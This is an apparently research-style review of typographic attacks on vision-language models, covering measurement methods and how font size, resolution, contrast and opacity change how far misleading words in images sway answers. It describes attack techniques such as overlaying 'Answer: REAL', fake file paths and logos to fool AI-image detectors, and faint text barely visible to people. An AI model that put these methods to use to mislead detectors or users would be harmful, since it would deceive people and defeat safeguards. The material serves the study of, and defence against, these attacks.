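# How the appearance and content of text in an image change its influence on a multimodal model's answer

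## How the influence of a written word in an image is measured

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input. Chat models of this kind answer in written language. They can read text in an image, and that text sometimes causes them to misidentify what the image shows. If a photograph shows a clock beside a sticky note that reads "taxi", and a user asks what the photograph shows, some models answer "taxi". How often this happens depends on the model and on the text's size, contrast with the background, position and language, as well as whether it is handwritten or printed and whether it makes sense in the scene. Researchers have mostly studied the effect as a security weakness, by deliberately adding misleading words to images. The same experiments also measure how much weight a model gives to writing in general, including signs and labels not meant to mislead.

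The clock and the taxi come from *SCAM* by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), a collection of photographs of objects with an unrelated word on a note next to them. When LLaVA-1.5, an open chat model from 2023, receives one of these photographs, it fits the image into a square 336 pixels wide and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 square patches, 576 in all, each 14 pixels wide. A vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numerical vectors, computes a vector for each patch that also includes information from other patches. A small connecting layer converts these vectors into the format in which the language model handles words. The language model then receives them together with the user's question and generates an answer, one fragment of a word at a time. No separate program reads the note and flags it as writing, so the patches showing the letters reach the language model as the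 same kind of input as the patches showing the clock face.

LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with captions. CLIP can also classify pictures without any language model. The user supplies candidate captions, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi". One encoder turns the image I into a vector f(I), the other turns each caption T into a vector g(T), and the caption with the highest cosine similarity wins:

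s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

Some of the experiments on lettering test CLIP alone, so their results are only indirect evidence about a chat model built on that encoder.

The effect dates back to CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (March 2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues described units inside CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. They then mislabelled household objects by hand and found that the labels often changed CLIP's classification. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduced a picture of an apple with the word "iPod" on a note, which CLIP classified as an iPod. OpenAI called such cases typographic attacks, a name still in use. These early results come from an encoder that sorted pictures into fixed categories and could not comment on them.

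### Legibility, salience and credibility

If doubling the size of the word "taxi" in an image makes a model answer "taxi" more often, the larger letters could have caused this in different ways.

Changing the appearance of text in an image could increase its influence on the answer in three ways. The change could improve legibility, which is whether the model can recover the characters at all. Letters much smaller than an image patch, or almost the same colour as their background, may leave no usable information in the vectors that represent the image. The change could also raise salience, which is how strongly readable text stands out from the rest of the image. Or it could raise credibility, which is how far the model treats text it has read as evidence for the answer. A large printed sign might count for more than a small scrawl even if the model reads both easily.

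Legibility is the easiest of these to check, because one can ask the model to transcribe the word. If the model can transcribe it only at the larger size, and the wrong answers also appear only at that size, legibility is the likely cause. The model itself has to do the transcribing, because people may be able to read text that it can't. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), models read only one of two superimposed layers of text, although people can make out both. Transcription is still an imperfect test, because a request to transcribe directs the model to the writing, unlike an ordinary question about the picture.

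If the model transcribes the word perfectly at both sizes and the larger word still changes more answers, the cause must be salience or credibility, not legibility. To isolate credibility, an experimenter keeps size, place and colour fixed and changes only what the text says. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection*, did this with photographs and AI-generated images. They overlaid file paths with folder names that implied either a real photograph or a fake. Their sample replies suggest that models accept a path implying AI generation as evidence but dismiss a path implying authenticity as misleading. A reply that describes the text as misleading shows that the model read it, so poor legibility can't explain why the text failed to sway the answer.

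A related approach is to ask a model two questions about the same scene, one that requires it to use the text and one that requires it to disregard the text. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) is a benchmark of such pairs. A model that gets only the first question right can evidently read the text but has trouble deciding when it matters. Recent models and existing defences did poorly at combining the two abilities.

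Most studies of lettering record only the model's final answer. When influence rises with letter size, they therefore usually can't separate the effect of the text being easier to read from the effect of it being more prominent. Separating the two requires also testing whether the model can transcribe the text at each size.

### Accuracy drop and attack success rate

The two most common measures both compare a model's answers on clean images with its answers on the same images after a conflicting word is added. A conflicting word suggests a different answer from the one the rest of the image supports.

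accuracy drop = accuracy on clean images − accuracy with the conflicting word

attack success rate = (images answered correctly when clean and wrongly with the word) ÷ (images answered correctly when clean)

Take 100 invented images with these results:

| | Right with the word | Wrong with the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong when clean | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

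Accuracy falls from 80% to 64%, a drop of 16 percentage points. The attack success rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The figures differ partly because the success rate excludes the 20 images that the model got wrong without the word. The accuracy drop is also smaller because the model got four of those images right when the word appeared.

When a model is nearly perfect on clean images, as most are on the *SCAM* photographs, the success rate and the accuracy drop are almost equal. They differ more when the model makes many mistakes on clean images. On one of the image sets that Lee and colleagues used, the open model GLM-4.6V-Flash, answering without a reasoning step, recognised only 95 of 1,000 AI-generated images as generated. File-path overlays had a success rate of 48.42%, which is 46 of those 95 images. The accuracy drop cannot exceed 4.6 points, because it is measured over all 1,000 images.

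Papers also define success differently. Goh and colleagues printed a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories, and counted a success only if CLIP's top category became the intended one. They divided by all 1,000 images, although CLIP had classified only 74.2% of them correctly before the text was added. The most effective texts reached a success rate of 97%. Lee and colleagues' definition would divide by fewer images and count any wrong answer as a success, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

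Neither measure detects a word's effect if the word makes the model less sure of the right answer but the model still gives that answer. A property of the lettering can therefore affect the vectors even when its measured effect is zero.

### Controls

The basic control is the clean image, without the added word. However, the two images differ in more than the word's meaning. The word covers part of the picture, and it may be on a piece of paper that was also added. The presence of writing can also suggest something about the image, such as that someone has edited it.

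Westerhoff and colleagues controlled for the note itself by painting over the handwriting in the note's colour. The blank note stays in the scene, so any difference in the model's answers between the two versions comes from the writing. This control doesn't show whether the word's meaning matters or whether any marks would have the same effect.

To separate the effect of what a text says from the effect of its presence in the image, Lee and colleagues also overlaid pairs of unrelated words, such as "piano basket", in the same size and position as their misleading text. One misleading overlay, the instruction "Answer: REAL", has exactly as many characters as "piano basket", so the two cover about the same area. The random words changed 21.46% of the correct "fake" verdicts by Ivy-xDetector, a model specialised in detecting AI-generated images, to "real", and the instruction changed 77.45%.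 Most of the instruction's effect therefore came from what it said, but some came from the presence of text alone.

The same random words changed only 0.19% of Ivy-xDetector's correct "real" verdicts to "fake". Lee and colleagues also overlaid text on images that the detector had initially misjudged. Random text corrected 74% of the real photographs it had called fake, but only 2% of the fakes it had called real. The mere presence of writing seems to push the detector towards "real". If the text only destroyed evidence by covering a strip of the image, we would expect errors in both directions. Without a random-text condition, researchers would have attributed this push to what the text said.

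Another control uses a true label instead of no text. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a sentence such as "This is a truck" on a picture of a car, then swapped it for "This is a car" in the same style and place. They tested 47 models on a benchmark of these and related conflicts. The difference in accuracy between the matching and conflicting versions is called the congruency effect, a term from psychology. Because the lettering is in the same place in both versions, this measure excludes the effect of covering part of the picture. The congruency effect is larger than the accuracy drop whenever true labels help. If the model in the worked example scored 90% with matching labels, its congruency effect would be 26 points, compared with an accuracy drop of 16.

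A model might respond to how the written word "taxi" looks without responding to its meaning. To test this, Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, built some word pairs that share a meaning but look different, and others that look alike but differ in meaning.

### The form of the question

Westerhoff and colleagues showed chat models a clock with a note reading "taxi" and asked, "What entity is depicted in the image?" The models had to reply with one letter, (a) for clock or (b) for taxi. This format can inflate the measured effect of the written word, because offering "taxi" as an option makes it a more plausible answer, and the models cannot give the natural answer, which would mention both the clock and the note.

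*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) offered only the true label and the written word as answers, because free answers must be mapped back to a list of labels, and that step introduces errors. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) used a longer list that contained the true class and every misleading one, in random order. Answer options can leak information, however, even in tests without conflicting words. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) lists this leakage among the biases that open questions remove.

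The clearest evidence that the caption options matter comes from CLIP. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first gave CLIP two captions for each altered picture, one naming the object and one naming the written word, then added captions that described both, like "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on top of it". Accuracy rose by 30% for a smaller version of CLIP and by 58% for a larger one. Much of the encoder's apparent confusion came from the lack of a fitting caption.

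The measured influence also depends on the instructions given to the model. When Cheng and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 for the letter of the right option straight away, a conflicting word in the image lowered its accuracy by 42.3 points. The drop was 18.2 points when they first had the model describe the image in detail and then look again for anything it had missed.

A figure such as "42 points" therefore applies only to a particular model and question. Comparisons within one study, such as between small and large letters, are safer because the question stays the same. But a question format that makes the model much more likely to answer with the written word can bring every condition close to the maximum and hide differences between them.

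### Three experiments on lettering

Much of the evidence on how a word's appearance changes its influence comes from three studies that share a basic idea but differ in almost everything else.

Cheng and colleagues took 1,570 ordinary images for four multiple-choice tasks: 500 for naming an object, 190 for naming the colour of something, 380 for counting, and 500 for questions that need everyday knowledge. They used a program to overlay a randomly chosen wrong answer on each finished picture, which was another category, colour, number, or offered option, depending on the task. They varied one factor at a time, with five letter sizes from 3 to 15 pixels, five degrees of opacity, 23 colours, and 16 positions in a four-by-four grid. This produced 76,930 altered images. They report accuracies, from which readers can calculate the drop in accuracy caused by the text.

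The models were LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023 and built on CLIP encoders. Cheng and colleagues also tested newer models, two sizes of LLaVA-1.6 and MiniGPT4-v2, but only with the style they had found most damaging, which was white, fully opaque, 15-pixel text near the middle of the image. The drop was 32.84 points for the smaller LLaVA-1.6, 16.31 for the larger and 5.49 for MiniGPT4-v2. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that more powerful models resist the text better. MiniGPT4-v2 doesn't fit that explanation well, because its language model is smaller than that of either LLaVA-1.6 version. It also uses a different vision encoder. Because the experiments varied one factor at a time, they show the separate effects of size and opacity but not whether shrinking text reduces its influence more when the text is faint.

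Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect to the text drawing the encoder's attention away from the object, which is essentially an explanation based on salience. They support it with heat maps of which image regions contributed most to an output. The maps cover a few example pictures and change with the wording of the caption or prompt, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

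In a September 2026 study, Lee and colleagues tested a narrower task, judging whether an image is real or AI-generated. They used 2,500 images from one collection and 1,909 from another. Besides random text, they tried four overlays that pointed to the wrong verdict: a bare class label such as "REAL", an instruction, a file path, and a logo (Getty Images for real, Google's Gemini for fake). The models included three specialised detectors (Ivy-xDetector, Veritas++ and BusterX++), the open models Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and the commercial GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They report each model's attack success rate, counting only images that the model had judged correctly without an overlay.

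The comparison of position, size and opacity used only two detectors, Ivy-xDetector and Veritas++, and 200 images, half of them real, that both detectors had judged correctly. The published figures combine the results for the four overlays and for both kinds of error, calling a real image AI-generated and the reverse. The task is also unusual, and writing may well influence a detector more than it influences a model that has to name an object. The signs of AI generation are often faint, whereas a clock looks clearly different from a taxi, and a claim about where an image came from is at least relevant to whether it is real.

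Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the Stroop task, a 1935 psychological test in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They printed each of ten colour words in each of ten inks on a white background. The word and ink match in 10 of the resulting 100 images and conflict in the other 90. CLIP and SigLIP-2, a later encoder of the same general type, chose among ten captions about the word ("The text says red") and, separately, among ten about the ink ("The text is written in red color"). On the conflicting images, CLIP picked the right word 97.8% of the time and the right ink 20.0% of the time. The word captions also test whether the model can read the word, a check that neither of the other two designs has built in.

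Teker and colleagues varied letter size, weight and contrast, and they also replaced the colour words with scrambled ones that keep the general look but lose the meaning. They compared against scrambled words instead of a clean image because removing the word would also remove the ink. They tested these variations only on the two encoders. They gave six models that generate text (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Kosmos-2, LLaVA-1.6, GIT and Qwen2-VL) just the basic 100 images, with the open question "What color is the word in this image?", and sorted the replies by whether they named the ink, the word, both or neither. The question is deliberately ambiguous, so a reply of "blue" to the word BLUE in red ink is not clearly a mistake. The wording of the question strongly affected the results. Qwen2-VL named the ink on 60.0% of conflicting images after a short question about ink colour, but on 31.1% after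 a longer one that told it to ignore the written word. Over nine further phrasings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

Few studies have tested how the appearance of text affects newer chat models. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 with overlays of a single size, position and opacity, so their results are evidence only about the text's content. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compares letter sizes on GPT-4o, Claude, Mistral and Qwen3-VL and finds that very small type has much less effect, but it measures whether models comply with requests presented as images of text. For questions about what a picture shows, applying results from LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP to current chat models is still an extrapolation.

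## Text size and image resolution

Software resizes an image to dimensions the vision encoder accepts, so letters that are 60 pixels high in the image file may be only 20 or even 5 pixels high when they reach the encoder. The height of the letters after resizing, relative to the size of the encoder's patches, is therefore a better guide to whether a model can read a word than their height in the original file.

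Suppose an image is 1,000 pixels square and carries a line of text at 6% of its side, the size that Lee and colleagues used in their main experiments. The font size is then 60 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 scales the image to 336 pixels, which leaves the text about 20 pixels high, or roughly one and a half 14-pixel patches. In general:

height in patches = font size × (encoder's input width ÷ longer side of the image) ÷ patch width

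The formula uses the longer side because the whole picture must fit in the encoder's square. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, the same 60-pixel text shrinks to 5 pixels, about a third of a patch. Letters are also shorter than the font size, which includes room for strokes that drop below the line. A capital is about 70% as tall as the font size, so about one patch high in the first example.

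### What current models receive

Newer models accept much larger images than LLaVA-1.5 does. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out what several services do to a large image before the model processes it. Most of the limits are in tokens, the units of input a model processes, and for most services one token corresponds to one small square of the image. Their rules imply the following for 60-pixel text in a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels:

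| Model | Treatment of large images | Text height on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | fits the image into 336 × 336 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | longer side at most 2,576 pixels, and at most 4,784 squares of 28 × 28 pixels | 33 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default setting | at most 1,120 tokens | about 35 pixels (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default setting | full size, but rejects images of more than 30,000 squares of 32 × 32 pixels | 60 pixels |
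| Qwen3.8-27B | at most 16,384 squares of 32 × 32 pixels | 60 pixels |

Google does not publish how many pixels a token covers, so Vohra and Xu estimated the Gemini figure from what the model could read.

They also tested how small letters can get before these models stop reading them. They printed random five-character codes on plain grey images of four sizes and measured the capital-letter height at which each model read half the codes exactly. On images 1,024 pixels wide, every model needed 6 pixels or less. On images 8,000 pixels wide, the height needed rose from 4.2 to 12.0 pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 4.2 to 13.2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Twelve pixels is still only 0.2% of the height of the largest image. The conditions were favourable, because a red ring marked each code and the prompt asked for it.

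Shrinking explains much of the change for Claude. Vohra and Xu ran both Claude models again under an older, stricter size limit. For the two largest image sizes, the current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side, so the smallest readable letters should have been 1.74 times as high under the old limit. The measured ratio on the 8,000-pixel images was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, but on images 4,096 pixels wide it was only about 1.55 for both.

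Shrinking can't be the only cause, however. Qwen3.8-27B received the three smaller image sizes unshrunk, yet the letter height it needed rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the images got larger. Letters of a fixed height fill a smaller share of a larger image, and that share may have its own effect.

To tile a photograph, a user sends an overview together with four or nine overlapping pieces cut from the original, so the service shrinks each piece less or not at all. Vohra and Xu tested tiling on 601 questions about small details in photographs. On the 304 questions where Claude already received the whole photograph at full size, tiling still raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu suggest that tiles help partly because a small object fills more of each image. The same should apply to a small sign, so a conflicting word on it could gain influence when a user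 or an automated agent tiles the photograph.

### Font size in two older models

The most detailed results on font size and conflicting words come from 2023 models. Cheng and colleagues overlaid a wrong answer on each picture at five font sizes. When the task was to name an object, accuracy changed as follows:

| Font size in source pixels | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 97.8% | 97.8% |
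| 3 | 81.2% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 61.0% | 97.4% |
| 9 | 47.6% | 94.8% |
| 12 | 42.6% | 72.8% |
| 15 | 40.0% | 62.2% |

LLaVA-1.5 already lost accuracy at the smallest text size, and its losses became smaller above 9 pixels. InstructBLIP's accuracy barely changed up to 9 pixels, then fell 22 points between 9 and 12 pixels.

A difference in input resolution could produce such a gap. Cheng and colleagues list LLaVA-1.5's input width as 336 pixels but give no figure for InstructBLIP, which normally takes images 224 pixels wide. If they used InstructBLIP at 224 pixels, the same letters were 1.5 times as large in LLaVA-1.5's input, and InstructBLIP should have needed letters 1.5 times as large in the source image for the same effect.

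Their results for all four tasks allow a rough check. For each model, one can interpolate between the tested sizes to find the font size at which it had lost half of the accuracy that it lost at 15 pixels:

| Task | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 4.8 pixels | 11.0 pixels | 2.3 |
| Naming a colour | 7.5 pixels | 12.6 pixels | 1.7 |
| Counting | 8.3 pixels | 11.1 pixels | 1.3 |
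| Everyday knowledge | 7.7 pixels | 11.3 pixels | 1.5 |

The ratio is close to 1.5 in three tasks, so input resolution could account for most of the difference. In object naming, the ratio is too large for resolution alone to explain, so something else must contribute. The ratios could also be underestimates, because InstructBLIP's accuracy was still falling steeply at 15 pixels and its true halfway point may be higher.

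The layer between the encoder and the language model may explain why text size affects some models more than others. LLaVA-1.5 passes on a vector for every patch, while InstructBLIP condenses the patches into a smaller, fixed set of vectors, which may lose small details. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) enlarged images of numbers without adding detail and asked models to read them. InstructBLIP improved gradually as the digits grew, while LLaVA-1.5's performance stayed fairly stable, which fits this explanation.

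The effect of 3-pixel text on LLaVA-1.5 is harder to explain. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the digits the same size on the image but varied the number of pixels used to draw them. All five models they tested, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, improved sharply as the original font size rose from 4 to 8 pixels and levelled off after that. Letters drawn at 3 pixels should therefore be unreadable, and enlarging the image afterwards can't restore the missing detail. Yet they lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 16.6 points in object naming and by less than 4 in the other three tasks.

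LLaVA-1.5 may not have needed to read the word, because it was choosing from a short list of answers that included it. A blurred shape of about the right length might have been enough to favour that option. Damage to the picture is a less likely explanation, since the same text lowered InstructBLIP's score by only 0.2 points. Cheng and colleagues did not test unrelated words of the same size, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

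### Size relative to the image

Because Cheng and colleagues do not state the dimensions of their source images, their pixel sizes can't be converted into patches. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the font size as a fraction of the image's shorter side. Their two specialised detectors judged whether images were real or AI-generated, and the pooled attack success rate rose with size:

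| Font size, as share of the shorter side | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 22.69% |
| 4% | 32.38% |
| 6% | 34.31% |
| 10% | 36.63% |

Enlarging the text from 2% to 4% raised the rate more than twice as much as enlarging it from 4% to 10%. Each rate pools 1,600 trials from only 200 images, so the two-point differences between neighbouring sizes at the upper end are weak evidence. Lee and colleagues also report that text at 10% frequently failed to render properly. Long overlays such as file paths may not have fitted, so some images at that size may have shown incomplete text.

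Photographs of real handwritten notes show a similar relationship. Westerhoff and colleagues recorded the share of each *SCAM* photograph filled by the sticky note. Mean accuracy across 99 encoders fell as that share increased. A blank note seems to do little harm. One of OpenAI's CLIP encoders chose the right label for 99.14% of the photographs when the writing was painted over, compared with 40.14% when the word was visible.

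The area of a note is only a rough measure of letter size, though, because people can write small on a large note. The photographers also did not vary the area while keeping everything else the same. A note may look large because the camera was close or because the object beside it is small.

This trend also cannot show whether readable words gain influence as they grow, because many words on the smaller notes may have been hard for the encoders to read. A square note that fills 4% of a square photograph is one fifth as wide as the photograph. In an encoder with a 224-pixel input, the note is about 45 pixels wide, so each letter of a five-letter word gets at most 9 pixels of width.

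### Patch size and input resolution

Smaller patches split the same word into more pieces. An encoder with a 224-pixel input produces 49 patch vectors if its patches are 32 pixels wide, 196 if they are 16, and 256 if they are 14. If splitting words into more pieces makes them easier to read, text should mislead encoders with smaller patches more often.

Among encoders trained on LAION-2B, Westerhoff and colleagues found that those with smaller patches were generally less accurate when the photograph contained a conflicting word. Accuracy was 74.68% with 32-pixel patches and 69.16% with 16-pixel patches. Three of the four encoders with 14-pixel patches scored between 61.93% and 62.96%, but the fourth, ViT-bigG-14, scored 70.89%.

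The encoders with 14-pixel patches are also larger networks, so they differ from the others in more than patch size. A cleaner comparison is between the 32-pixel and 16-pixel versions of the same base network, trained on the same data. In five of the six such pairs in the full results, the 16-pixel version was less accurate, by 5.5 to 21.1 points. In the sixth, trained on LAION-400M, it was about 5 points more accurate. Training also matters a good deal. A second ViT-g-14, also trained on LAION-2B, scored 69.25%, over 7 points above the one in the main comparison.

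Raising the input resolution has mixed effects on accuracy. It spreads each letter over more patches, as using smaller patches does, so it should lower accuracy if smaller patches do so by making letters easier to read. Raising the input resolution of OpenAI's ViT-L-14 from 224 to 336 pixels did lower its accuracy, from 40.14% to 33.85%, but a SigLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches improved from 81.40% at its standard resolution to 85.70% at 512 pixels.

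A likely reason is that a sharper image also shows the object in more detail. Once the word is readable, extra resolution may help the encoder recognise the clock more than it helps it read "taxi". When Lee and colleagues shrank images with the overlays already added to 90%, 75% and 50% of their size, the overlays' success rate rose even though the letters were smaller. The detectors also made more errors on shrunken images without overlays, so they attribute at least part of the rise to the loss of visual evidence. Low resolution therefore doesn't reliably protect a model from conflicting text, because it reduces a word's influence only if the word becomes unreadable before the object becomes hard to recognise.

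### Letters too large for the image

In one experiment, larger letters had less influence. Teker and colleagues showed CLIP colour words in coloured ink at four font sizes on an image 256 pixels square. CLIP's choice matched the written word in 97% of images at 48 points, 95% at 72, 89% at 90 and 77% at 108. Over the same range, matches with the ink colour rose from 13% to 33%. (The two shares add up to 110% because the ten images in which word and ink agree count towards both.)

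Teker and colleagues note that at 108 points the letters overflow the image, which makes the words harder to read. Some words probably overflowed at smaller sizes too. In ordinary capitals, "ORANGE" is more than four times as wide as its font size. If one point corresponds to one pixel, the word is about 210 pixels wide at 48 points and more than 300 at 72, the second size tested, where parts of its outer letters would be cut off. "RED" would still fit at 108 points.

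The results for narrow lettering support this explanation. At the usual size of 90 points, CLIP matched the written word in 88% or 89% of images when the letters were light, normal or bold, but in 97% when they were narrow, the same as the result at 48 points. SigLIP-2 identified the word in every image at all four sizes, so some encoders may need only part of a word when there are just ten colours to choose from. The decline in CLIP is therefore best treated as a loss of legibility, not as evidence that very large words have less influence.

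### Larger text covers more of the scene

The area a word covers increases with the square of its font size. If characters are on average half as wide as the font size, a 12-character overlay such as "Answer: REAL" covers 0.24% of a square image when the font size is 2% of the image's height, and 6%, or 25 times as much, when it is 10%.

Larger text covers more of the image, which could change a model's answers even if the word were equally readable at both sizes. A large overlay can hide the part of the object that identifies it, which weakens the evidence for the right answer. It also increases the share of vectors passed to the language model that represent lettering rather than the scene. This second effect is closer to what salience means.

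Lee and colleagues leave their random-text condition out of the pooled rates they report for different text sizes, so those rates do not show how much of the rise comes from larger text covering more of the image.

### Threshold or continuing influence

If size mattered only for legibility, a word's influence would rise until the model could read it and then level off, whereas it would keep rising if size also added salience. Most of the measured curves have a steep part followed by a much flatter one. In object naming, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell 33.6 points as the text grew from 3 to 9 pixels, but only 7.6 points from 9 to 15. In colour naming, its accuracy did not fall at all between 12 and 15 pixels. The tests stopped while InstructBLIP's accuracy was still dropping quickly, so they don't show how larger text would affect it.

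The slow rise in the flatter part of each curve could come from averaging over many images, even if no single word gains influence after it becomes readable. A word on a busy background may become readable only at a larger size than a word on a plain one. On the uniform grey images that Vohra and Xu used, many models went from reading few codes to reading nearly all of them between one tested size and the next. Photographs with varied backgrounds would spread such jumps over a range of sizes, so the average would continue to rise slowly.

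Models' accuracy in reading text in ordinary photographs varies gradually with the text's size. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) grouped questions about text in photographs by how much of the image the relevant text filled. Accuracy was lower in the group with the smallest text than in the group with the largest, by 23 points for InstructBLIP and 11 for LLaVA-1.5. Cropping the photograph around the text significantly improved accuracy for small text, which indicates that size itself caused much of the difficulty.

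Text that is not misleading provides better evidence that size has an effect beyond legibility. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B images of written passages and asked questions that the passages answered. Shi enlarged the same images in steps, so each version contained the same information. As the characters grew from 9 to 15 pixels, the share of questions for which the model could transcribe the answer rose from 49% to 86%, then levelled off. When the model answered directly from the image, its accuracy kept rising, from 64% at 15 pixels to 81% at 24. Between those sizes, enlarging the text evidently helped the model use words it could already read.

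The same might be true of a conflicting word, but Shi's task also required the model to pick out the right words among many, since most of the wrong answers were other names from the same passage. A single word on a sticky note does not require this. The difference between reading and using text was also small or absent in models that reason before answering, because they usually quoted the passage in their reasoning. For these models, size may stop mattering sooner after a word becomes readable.

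Even when type is large and clear, models can do worse with text in an image than with the same text as ordinary input. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared nine models' performance on the two formats, using font sizes from 9 to 48 points for the images. Very small type widened the gap for most of the models. With clearer type, the gap almost disappeared for a few, but several still did much worse with the image, so legibility was not their only difficulty.

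The evidence suggests that text size matters mainly because it affects legibility, which improves gradually over a range of sizes. Enlarging an already readable word appears to have a much smaller effect, and coverage could account for some of it. For current models, most of the sizes in these experiments may already be large enough that further enlargement makes little difference. In a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, text at 2% of the shorter side has a font size of 60 pixels, which shrinks to 33 pixels by the time the image reaches Claude. That is still several times the height at which Claude can read printed codes. If enlarging such a word still changes Claude's answers, the cause is probably salience or coverage.

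## Contrast, opacity and colour

The luminance contrast of a written word is the difference in brightness between its letters and whatever lies behind them. Black letters on white paper have the highest possible contrast, and letters in the same colour as the paper have none. Opacity is a setting for overlaid text, which someone has added to an image digitally. It is the share of the text's own colour in the final pixels, and the picture behind supplies the rest:

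result = opacity × text + (1 − opacity) × background

Software applies this formula separately to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which usually run from 0 to 255. White text at 20% opacity on a mid-grey background of 128 comes out at 0.2 × 255 + 0.8 × 128, or about 153. That is 25 levels brighter than the grey around it. On a pale background of 230, the same text comes out at 235, a difference of only 5 levels. Subtracting the background from both sides of the formula gives the general rule:

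difference from the background = opacity × (text − background)

Text at the same opacity can therefore have different contrast on different backgrounds. Fully opaque white text differs from the pale background by 25 levels, and white text at 20% opacity differs from mid-grey by the same amount. In an experiment that varies text opacity on ordinary photographs, each opacity setting covers a wide range of contrasts, and the published averages combine them.

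### Opacity in photographs

*Typographic Attacks in Large Multimodal Models Can be Alleviated* (Cheng, Xiao and Xu, 2024) first reported the experiments that became *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*. In its results table, overlaying a wrong answer at 20% opacity had practically no effect on LLaVA-1.5, which named the object correctly in 97.6% of pictures, compared with 97.8% without text. Accuracy fell to 50.8% at 60% opacity and 39.6% at 100%.

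The figures probably come from the text-size experiment, however, because the LLaVA-1.5 results for size and opacity seem to be swapped. In their discussion, Cheng and colleagues report a loss of 16.6 points for text at 20% opacity and 11 points for 6-pixel text, but their table lists those losses under 3-pixel text and 40% opacity, respectively. Swapping the two sets of results makes the table match the discussion. InstructBLIP's size and opacity results switch places between the first version of the study and the later one, possibly because someone corrected that model's column but missed LLaVA-1.5's.

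LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in the four tasks was as follows, with both readings of the object-naming results:

| Opacity | Object, as published | Object, after exchange | Colour | Counting | Everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 97.8% | 97.8% | 89.5% | 74.7% | 88.3% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 81.2% | 69.5% | 66.3% | 78.9% |
| 40% | 86.8% | 61.0% | 64.2% | 56.8% | 64.2% |
| 60% | 50.8% | 47.6% | 60.0% | 47.6% | 56.9% |
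| 80% | 40.2% | 42.6% | 60.0% | 39.7% | 51.9% |
| 100% | 39.6% | 40.0% | 59.5% | 35.3% | 48.5% |

After the exchange, object naming resembles the other tasks. Text at 20% opacity lowered LLaVA-1.5's scores by 8 to 20 points and InstructBLIP's by 3 to 11. For LLaVA-1.5, each further step towards full opacity reduced scores in most tasks by less than the one before.

The exchange also changes what the study shows about text size. Text of 3 pixels would have lowered LLaVA-1.5's object-naming accuracy by only 0.2 points, so its ability to use such small letters would no longer need explaining. The font size that causes half of the accuracy loss seen at 15 pixels would rise from 4.8 to 7.5 pixels for LLaVA-1.5. The ratio of InstructBLIP's corresponding font size to LLaVA-1.5's would therefore fall from 2.3 to about 1.5, which input resolution alone could explain.

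Lee and colleagues controlled contrast better by choosing black or white text according to the brightness of the background at that spot. If they switched at mid-grey, opaque text differed from the average background by at least 127 levels, text at 5% opacity by 6 to 13 levels, and text at 95% opacity by 121 to 242.

For the two specialised detectors, the pooled attack success rate was 12.50% with text at 5% opacity, 24.44% at 20%, 30.44% at 40% and 34.31% at 95%. The success rate at 20% opacity was about 70% of the rate at 95%, and raising opacity from 40% to 95% added less than 4 percentage points.

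The result at 5% opacity is the most surprising, but the content of the text may not have caused all of it. The opacity comparison had no random-text condition. In the main experiment, unrelated words at 95% opacity changed 21% to 25% of the two detectors' correct "fake" verdicts and less than 2% of their correct "real" ones. The average over both detectors and both kinds of error is about 12%, almost the same as the rate for misleading overlays at 5% opacity. Faint random words would presumably have had a smaller effect, and the main experiment used more images, so the match could be a coincidence. Separate rates for the two kinds of error would have helped, because if most of the errors at 5% opacity were fakes that the detectors called real, the presence of marks in the image would be a likely cause.

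### Text that people can barely see

A vision encoder receives pixel values as numbers, so the limits of human sight don't apply to it. If letters differ from a uniform background by only 5 levels, or 2% of the full range, their outlines are still the only pattern in that area. In a photograph, grain and texture can make neighbouring pixels differ by more than 5 levels, which could hide the same letters.

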